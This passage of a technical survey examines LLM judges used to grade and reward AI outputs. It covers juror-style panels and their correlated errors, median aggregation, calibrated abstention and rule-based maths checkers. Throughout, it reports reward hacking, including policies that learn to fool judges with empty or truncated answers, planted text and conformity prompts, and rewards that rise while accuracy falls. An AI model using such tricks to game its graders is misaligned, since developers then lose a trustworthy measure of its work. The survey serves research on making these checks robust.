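Among the newer models in the audit, Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns, a lone opening bracket, but accepted it on 85% of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the patterns on more than 1.5% of the problems. Newer judges may have fewer of the known faults, but the audit tested only a fixed list of patterns. That list would have missed the fault that ruined the runs with General-Verifier, because a solution that breaks off halfway contains real mathematical work and fits none of the 14 patterns.

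## What a panel of different judges adds

Training a judge on adversarial examples requires access to its weights and mainly protects against the kinds of manipulation that the examples cover. A developer whose judges are commercial models can instead show the same response to several of them and combine their verdicts. Such a panel helps if its members make different mistakes. The training runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* offer some evidence that judges do, since Qwen3-30B rewarded empty responses while General-Verifier rewarded solutions that broke off halfway.

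### The jury theorem and the first panels

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose each juror picks the right one of two verdicts with the same probability p, p is above one half, and the jurors err independently. A majority is then right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For a jury of three,

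P(majority is right) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. The same happens when one misled judge votes repeatedly.

Panels of judge models became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared one with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel combined three smaller models from different companies: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the majority verdict became the panel's verdict. The table shows agreement with human markers on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

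| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. Some of GPT-4's weakness came from its prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

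Verga and colleagues also wanted to reduce favouritism, because judges tend to overrate answers from their own model family. When GPT-4 ranked chatbots, it put another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters put it fourth. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.88 for its two best members and 0.82 for GPT-4.

### Nine judges, about two votes

The jury theorem depends on independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far judge models fall short of this independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was to classify pairs of sentences, rather than to mark another model's work. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.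 On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if two judges always err on the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average on MNLI was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If each of k judges has an error with variance σ² and the average correlation is φ, the variance of their mean error is

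σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

For n independent judges it would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and the first five already provide 1.96. As k grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ φ, about 2.6, so adding more similarly correlated judges could never bring the total to three.

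Kohli repeated the measurement on RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The table also shows how accurate a majority vote would be if judges with the same error rates made their errors independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
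| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of its best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy expected with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI but did worse on the other three datasets. Removing a judge often improved the panel. On MNLI, six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

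Full agreement was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong label, but these nine did so on 29 items. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous items. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people chose the label counted as correct. The same formula gives only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten randomly drawn human labels, so ambiguous items lower the count even for people. But ambiguity can't explain the whole loss, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

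Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

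More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped either, since reweighting can't recover information that none of the votes contain. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct labels, and a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI.

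### Comparing a panel with its members

Kohli reconciles these results with those of Verga and colleagues by pointing out that a panel can easily beat an average judge without beating the best one. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points but its best member by only 0.2.

Verga and colleagues emphasised their panel's advantage over GPT-4, which was not on the panel. Their table also shows how the panel compared with its own best member, and these results are closer to Kohli's. The panel's kappa was higher by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and lower by 0.006 on HotpotQA. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A panel of cheap models may well outperform one expensive model that suits the task badly, but it improves little on its own best member.

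However, Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples can choose the best judge for the task. For a developer without them, a panel somewhat reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

Adding many more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The spread of the judges' labels matched the spread of human opinion on each item as well as the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did. If further judges resembled the first 32, even an unlimited number would add at most 6% to these figures.

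Choosing members more carefully helps slightly. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with others from the pool. The best swaps removed judges that ranked in the top six for accuracy and brought in judges from the bottom half. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, but a measure of how varied the errors were rose by 25% to 56%. The strongest judges tended to duplicate one another, so replacing one of them with a weaker but different judge did not reduce the panel's accuracy. Li and colleagues used human labels to choose the swaps, so a developer using this method would need some too.

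### One judge that is badly wrong

Averaging judges' scores poses another problem, because one very wrong score can outweigh several accurate ones. If one judge in a panel of N is off by an amount D, the mean moves by D ÷ N. Adding judges reduces the effect of an error of fixed size, but if nothing limits D, one judge can move the mean by any amount.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, describe how this can happen without an attacker. A judge may give nearly everything the top score, or write its scores in a form that the software can't read and records as zero. The 13 open-weight judges they tested produced unreadable scores for an average of 0.6% of prompts on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge did so for 33%.

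Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest:

choose z to minimise ‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖

Each y holds one judge's scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. If the judges score only one quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The geometric median resists outliers because each judge's scores pull it towards them with equal force, however far away they are, whereas their pull on the mean grows with distance. As long as fewer than half of the scores are corrupted, the combined pull of the others can always outweigh the pull of the corrupted ones.

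There is also a limit on how far the result can stray. If all but a share α of the judges are within a distance r of the true scores, and α is below one half, the geometric median is within

r × (1 − α) ÷ √(1 − 2α)

of the true scores. For a panel of three with one corrupted judge, this is 1.15r, whatever the corrupted judge reports. The limit goes to infinity as α approaches one half.

An example with a single score from 1 to 5 shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a bad attempt has a true score of 1.

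| Judges' scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 3.7 | 5 |

If one judge on a panel of three is fooled, the median excludes its inflated score, while the mean overrates the attempt. If two are fooled, the median is full marks, but the lower score from the judge that detected the fault still reduces the mean. The median is therefore the worse choice once a manipulation works on most of the panel.

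Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on responses from three benchmarks. They replaced up to 50% of the scores, chosen at random, with false ones and measured the typical error of the combined scores. On HelpSteer 2, where people had rated responses from 0 to 4, they replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random mixtures of the lowest and highest scores. A panel of three small judges then had a typical error of 1.18 when they combined its ratings with the geometric median, and about 1.45 when they used the mean.

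Acharya and colleagues also compared this panel with a single judge 18 times its size, Mistral Large 3, whose typical error was 1.55 at the same rate of corruption. That comparison favours any panel, because a single judge has no other scores to offset its corrupted ones. It is fairer to compare the two ways of combining the same three judges' scores, and the geometric median's error was 19% lower than the other method's.

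The largest differences appeared when false scores could lie far outside the scale. At a corruption rate of 40%, the typical error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, both useless on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, two or more of three judges are corrupted 35% of the time, and the geometric median then fails too. Rejecting any score outside the scale would prevent most of these errors.

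The geometric median had less of an advantage under other conditions. When false scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores, its error differed from the mean's by at most 0.3. Without corruption, its error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, though usually by less than 1%. The mean was also slightly better when the false scores were scattered evenly around the truth, because averaging cancels such errors. The geometric median therefore protects against a judge that sometimes malfunctions, and usually adds little error when no judge does.

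### Requiring every judge to agree

A developer who worries more about accepting failed attempts than about rejecting correct ones can require every judge to accept an attempt. If the judges err independently, the panel's false positive rate and recall are the products of its members' rates. Three such judges, each with a false positive rate of 30% and a recall of 90%, would together accept 0.3³ = 2.7% of failed attempts and 0.9³ = 72.9% of correct ones.

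If the three judges always give the same verdict, the panel performs no better than a single judge, with a false positive rate of 30% and recall of 90%. Real panels fall between this case and full independence. The middle row of the table assumes that the judges all give one shared verdict 39% of the time and decide independently otherwise, which produces the average correlation that Kohli measured.

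| Judges' errors | All must accept: false positives | All must accept: recall | Majority: false positives | Majority: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 72.9% | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 13.4% | 79.6% | 24.9% | 94.4% |
| Identical | 30% | 90% | 30% | 90% |

With this correlation, requiring agreement still cuts false positives by more than half, but the rate is five times what it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Requiring agreement also makes the panel reject twice as many correct attempts as a single judge. A majority vote preserves recall but removes only about a sixth of the false positives.

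Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured this trade-off on database queries. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 questions about an online shop, 492 in all. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases. The same six models also served as judges, in every possible panel of one to six members, and a panel accepted a query only if all its members did.

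Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones, and for the best single judge, recall minus false positive rate was just under 0.4. The best panels of two or three judges were only slightly better, still accepting nearly all correct queries but with false positive rates somewhat below 60%. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, all three would accept the same wrong query only 22% of the time, so these judges probably shared many errors. Panels of four or five had low false positive rates but also rejected noticeably more correct queries.

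A panel's makeup mattered as much as its size. Panels that included the two strongest models tended to do best, and panels with weaker members often came last. Results also depended on which model had written the queries, and one of the weaker models did no better than guessing when it judged its own queries. The false positive rates are uncertain because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly and so produced few wrong queries.

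The unanimity rule in *ZeroGUI* applies to repeated verdicts by one model, which share that model's systematic errors. The researchers chose to reduce false positives because these did more harm than false negatives in their experiments. They suggest that a policy learns what to repeat from a reward, but learns little about what to do instead when it gets none. A unanimous panel may therefore suit training better than testing, where each success it wrongly rejects lowers the score.

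Newer judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had taken planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. In the 23 cases where the two judges agreed and the human label was clear, their shared verdict matched it 18 times, or 78%. Each judge alone matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. Shared verdicts were therefore barely more accurate than a single judge's on these runs, though the set is too small and too hard to show how reliable agreement is in general.

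### Panels and manipulated answers

Neither Kohli nor Acharya and colleagues tested their judges on manipulated answers. Kohli's judges saw ordinary sentences and responses. Acharya and colleagues altered each judge's score separately, after the judge had given it. But a manipulation is part of the answer, so every judge on the panel reads it, and it may fool several of them at once.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether judge models would accept empty phrases as responses. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and o1 6.0%. Even if Llama's and Qwen's errors overlapped as little as possible, both would accept the same phrase at least 47% of the time. A majority vote of the three models would therefore have a false positive rate at least that high, even though they come from three different companies. If all three had to accept, the rate would be at most 6%,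 which is o1's own rate.

Other manipulations work on fewer judges. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to fool one of two NVIDIA Nemotron reward models, its responses did not fool the other. A panel could catch such attacks as long as the attacker searches against only one of its members. An attacker or policy that receives the whole panel's score will search for text that fools the panel as a whole.

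Few studies have directly tested panels on manipulated answers. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that planted text succeeded less often against larger panels of different models. Al Masoud and colleagues call such panels the strongest defence in that study.

A panel did not prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a policy trained on school arithmetic problems. Its reward was the average of four models' confidence that a solution was correct. These models were the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and the policy's accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. All four models were small, and one of them changed during training, so a panel of stronger, fixed judges might resist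 hacking for longer. The experiment did not test other ways of combining the judgments, such as a median or a veto.

Theory gives some idea of how much time a panel buys. Afrin and Shihab analysed a search that generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from the panel. If the judges' errors have no extreme tails and no constant offset, the expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen response is at most

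√(2v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error, or a slightly larger bound on it. With a single judge whose errors have a variance of 1, a search through 100 responses gives a limit of 3.0. For nine such judges with the correlation that Kohli measured, v is 1 ÷ 2.18 and the limit falls to 2.1. With nine independent judges, it would be 1.0. The search can make up for the correlated panel by generating more responses, and at about 23,000 the limit is back at 3.0.

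That number is small compared with the 76,800 responses in one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs, although a training run spreads its responses over many prompts. The formula also applies to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same bounds as the search learns. A policy that has learned a manipulation would probably violate that condition, because it would no longer depend on chance to produce the panel's shared error.

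Detecting an error that the whole panel shares takes an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab warn against using only a stronger judge for this, because random error in its scores looks exactly like a shared error and makes the panel seem worse than it is. They show that two outside measures solve the problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. A program that checks answers exactly and a judge from outside the panel come closer to meeting that condition than two similar language models do.

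## Judges that abstain when unsure, with a bound on their errors

A panel returns a verdict on every attempt, even one that misleads all its members. A judge with an abstention rule gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough, and leaves the rest to another check or a person. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applies such a rule to predicting the winners of A/B tests, and traces the idea to Chow's work on prediction with an option to reject a case.

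Newer methods let a developer choose a maximum error rate, then use labelled cases to work out how confident the judge must be to stay below it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) did this for judges that choose the better of two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extended it to judges that mark factual answers as true or false without a reference answer.

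### Measuring confidence

Badshah and colleagues read off the probability p that the judge gives to the word "True" at the point where it writes its verdict. They turn this into a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

uncertainty = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 0.06 when p is 0.99 and 0.61 when p is 0.7, and it peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. Computing it requires the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

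A judge's own probabilities can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge should ask for guidance when it is unsure, but warns that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points on one benchmark. The gap was the same when they asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

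To fix this, they simulate several human annotators. They show the judge five examples of one annotator's preferences and ask for a verdict, then repeat this for four other annotators. The confidence in a response is the average of the five probabilities. If the simulated annotators prefer response A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the confidence in A is 0.7. This method reduced GPT-4-turbo's average gap to 9.5 points. Agreement across a panel of different models is a poor substitute because, as Kohli found, the models share many errors.

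### Setting the threshold

Both methods set the threshold in much the same way:

1. The developer collects labelled cases like those the judge will mark, called the calibration set, and runs the judge on them.
2. For a given threshold, the developer keeps the cases where the judge is confident enough and counts the wrong verdicts among them.
3. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, gives an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with a probability of at least δ.
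4. The developer picks the loosest threshold that keeps this upper limit at or below the chosen maximum, α.

Suppose α and δ are both 5% and the judge makes no mistakes on the retained cases. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get 59 cases in a row right with probability 0.95^59 = 0.048. With 58 cases the probability would be 0.051, so the developer needs at least 59 to claim "at most 5% errors" at 95% confidence. With one mistake the developer needs 93 cases, and with five mistakes 208, so the observed error rate has to be well below 5%.

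Jung and colleagues also tried a simpler rule without this margin, which picks the loosest threshold with an observed error rate below 10% on the calibration set. Under that rule, GPT-4-turbo reached 90% agreement with people on new cases in only 47.5% of runs.

Trying many thresholds creates another problem, because one of them may pass by luck. Jung and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order from the strictest to the loosest and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then get through only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. Their guarantee is

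P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It concerns the average over all the verdicts the judge gives, so the error rate on a particular kind of case can be much higher.

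Badshah and colleagues need two thresholds, one for a first verdict and one for a second verdict after a web search. They try every pair and keep the one with the highest coverage, the share of cases that receive a verdict. Their proof covers any pair fixed in advance, but not the pair this search selects. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold selected on calibration data as a separate statistical question.

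Badshah and colleagues also offer a corrected version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, which raises the minimum number of error-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 328. In their main test, the correction lowered coverage on the TriviaQA dataset from 12% to zero at a 5% limit and from 63% to 1% at a 10% limit. On the other three datasets, coverage at a 5% limit was zero even without the correction. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too severe, because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases, and they use uncorrected thresholds for their main results. Those results therefore provide experimental support for the method but lack the full guarantee.

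### Stronger judges and web searches

Jung and colleagues pass each uncertain case to a stronger judge. Mistral-7B judges every case first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if confidence is still too low. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that the earlier judges passed on. Dividing δ equally among the three judges extends the guarantee to the whole chain.

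The table shows results with δ set to 10%, so at least 90% of runs should meet the target. Each row covers 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, with about 400 to 500 cases for calibration.

| Dataset | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot responses) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
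| Auto-J (chatbot responses, ties allowed) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena cases and 63% of the Auto-J cases. The chain did better while relying mostly on weaker models. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the chain's verdicts. The chain tended to abstain on cases that people also found contentious. Annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the others.

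Badshah and colleagues keep the same judge and give it more evidence when it is unsure. The system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for a person. They tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They split the questions at random 100 times, each time using half for calibration and half for testing. The labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with reference answers.

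The table shows average results for the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, on answers written by Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the error rate among the judge's verdicts, then its coverage.

| Dataset | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4%, 21% | 9%, 78% | 14%, 100% |
| PopQA | 2%, 19% | 9%, 89% | 12%, 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2%, 2% | 8%, 26% | 18%, 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0%, 0% | 5%, 5% | 18%, 81% |

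The average error rate stayed within the limit for every judge, dataset and answering model. Jung and colleagues' last column measures how often a single split went over the limit, which an average doesn't show. Coverage of 100% means the judge never abstained, because its verdicts were accurate enough even with every case included. At a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset.

Badshah and colleagues tried to improve the measure of confidence by fine-tuning a small adapter to predict whether Qwen3-8B's verdicts were correct. At a 5% error limit, this raised coverage on PopQA from zero to 71% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to zero.

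The second attempt greatly increased coverage. On HotpotQA at a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B covered 5% of cases with its first verdict alone and 74% with the full method. It covered 57% with the second prompt but no search results, so most of the gain on this dataset came from the change of prompt.

The limit applies to how often the judge disagrees with the labels, so it is only as meaningful as the labels are accurate. When the researchers labelled answers by exact match with the reference, Qwen3-14B's coverage on Natural Questions at a 15% limit dropped from 56% to zero. Exact matching marks many correct answers as wrong, so the judge is counted as making an error when it accepts them.

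### Confident verdicts on manipulated work

Nobody appears to have tested an abstaining judge on manipulated attempts. Abstention should stop some weak manipulations, since a small shift in the judge's estimate can leave it less certain. Suppose a judge gives a failed attempt a 0.3 probability of being correct. A manipulation that raises this to 0.6 increases the uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.67, and the judge may abstain. One that raises it to 0.95 lowers the uncertainty to 0.20, so the judge becomes more likely to give a wrong verdict instead of abstaining. Simulated annotators have the same weakness, because all five verdicts come from one model reading the same text.

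A judge can also stay within the bound while confidently accepting every manipulated failure. If 40 of its 1,000 verdicts are mistakes of this kind, they alone give it an error rate of 4%, so it still meets a 5% limit if it makes no more than ten other mistakes.

Those 40 mistakes can do more damage in training than a 4% error rate would imply, because the bound counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, but only accepted attempts earn a reward. If just 100 of the 1,000 attempts are correct and the judge accepts them all, 40 of its 140 rewards, or 29%, go to manipulative attempts. A developer could limit the share of false rewards by applying the same calculation to accepted attempts alone, but neither paper reports this.

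*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tests a related rule on models that answer multiple-choice questions. The system keeps every option that a model rates as likely enough, with a threshold calibrated to keep the right option 90% of the time. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it passes the question to a person. Hu and Su then showed the models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. With that conversation in view, the system kept the right option in only 74% of cases.

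When the conversation changed the combined answer of four models from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer without escalating 12% of the time. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%. An attacker could also hide the damage by targeting only the tenth of questions on which the models were least confident. The right option then survived 52% of the time in that group, down from 92%, but the overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but the experiment shows that text in the prompt can make a calibrated system confidently wrong.

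### Calibration during training

Training a policy also breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues say that developers must recalibrate whenever the model being judged changes. On PopQA with a 15% error limit, Qwen3-14B could mark all of Qwen3-8B's answers with an error rate of 12%. With search results, its error rate on answers from Llama 3.1 70B was 23%. A threshold set on the first model's answers would therefore probably exceed the limit on the second's, even without any manipulation.

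Jung and colleagues had more success when they changed the models being judged. They calibrated their chain of judges on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from another, and it still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But those chatbots had not been trained using the judges' verdicts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how a judge's errors change when a policy learns from them. Qwen3-4B answered school arithmetic problems, graded its own work without reference answers, and trained on those verdicts. Its answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. After training, the original judge accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 65%. Its error rate over all verdicts rose from about 52% to 73%. This judge never abstained, so the experiment can't show how many of the new errors a confidence threshold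 would have caught. But a calibration set collected before the training would have underestimated the judge's error rate afterwards.

Developers could recalibrate regularly on the policy's latest responses, but a random sample of 59 has a 55% chance of missing a manipulation that appears in 1% of responses. The calibration cases must also be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

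### What an abstention should earn

A training system has to do something with the responses that a judge won't mark. It can give them no reward, leave them out, or send them to another check. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a prompt, three of them correct. The judge accepts two correct responses, rejects four failures, and abstains on one correct response and one failure. GRPO, which compares each response with its group, would then give these advantages:

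| Treatment of abstentions | Accepted responses | Rejected responses | Correct response without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the group | +1.41 | −0.71 | No update |
| Marked correctly by another check | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

Giving abstentions zero reward is the most cautious way to avoid rewarding failures, but it turns every abstention on correct work into a false negative. If a judge gives a verdict on 60% of correct attempts and accepts 95% of those, its effective recall is 57%. The loss probably falls mainly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the judge abstains on the only correct response in a group and accepts no others, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns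 nothing from that prompt.

Zero rewards also discourage responses that are hard to judge. This may lead a policy to write more clearly, or to avoid unusual but correct solutions. A related filter in *Drop the Act* (2026) gives some responses zero reward when a fixed probe suggests that their written reasoning is unfaithful.

Leaving the response out avoids penalising correct work, but the policy then learns nothing from that response. Failed responses that are hard to judge also avoid the −0.71 penalty, so training does less to discourage them. The closest evidence is on responses cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising these responses adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

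A second check can recover the correct response, but it takes more computation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried this during training with a reward model that compares two responses. They sent a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, if the pair looked unlike the reward model's training data. If DeepSeek-R1 called a tie, the two responses counted as equal in quality.

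On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares chatbot responses with those of a reference model, the starting policy won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending about as many randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%. The gain is small, and Xu and colleagues did not set their threshold to meet an error limit or test manipulated responses.

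No published training run seems to have taken its rewards from a judge with a calibrated abstention rule. Gupta and Joshi list none among the defences in their survey. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to inspect an application when the existing evidence is insufficient, and gives the judge its lowest reward if it never reaches a verdict.

The choice of second check matters, because a stronger judge may make the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, the policy trained only on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, but a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family also accepted more of its wrong answers, 77% instead of 57%. Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the model. A judge told to solve the problem and compare answers still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but this fell to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This approach needs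 a judge that can solve the problem itself.

A manipulation that the first judge accepts with confidence also never reaches a second check. To find those, developers would have to check a random sample of confident acceptances as well as the uncertain cases.

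## Combining a rule-based checker with a model in mathematics

In mathematics, an ordinary program can first compare the final answer with a reference answer. A language model then checks only the answers that the program rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this combination on fixed responses and then used it to reward policies in training.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it equals the reference. The researchers compared three such checkers. The simplest, from the training library VERL, mostly matches strings. The other two, Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, parse the mathematical notation first, so they recognise more answers that equal the reference but are written differently.

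All three depend on equivalence rules written in advance, and nobody can foresee every form an answer might take. In one case, the reference answer was π/4, and the checker marked the policy's answer of 45° wrong even though the two angles are equal.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and had four models write 2,000 responses per dataset. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93). The table shows recall on responses from the strongest of the four models, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate test on science and finance questions.

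| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was at least 98% throughout, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right.

Recall also depended on which model wrote the responses. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% for the two DeepSeek reasoning models and was higher for two weaker Qwen models. The researchers attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers take more complicated forms. Model strength can't be the only factor, because recall, as inferred from the averages, was slightly lower for the smaller DeepSeek model than for the larger one.

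Many false negatives come from how a checker is set up. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. The audit also found a rare false positive in a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

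### The rule decides first

In the hybrid, an answer that the rule accepts is final. The model sees only the rejected answers, and it can overturn a rejection. Therefore

hybrid recall = rule's recall + (1 − rule's recall) × model's recall on rejected answers

hybrid false positive rate = rule's rate + (1 − rule's rate) × model's rate on rejected answers

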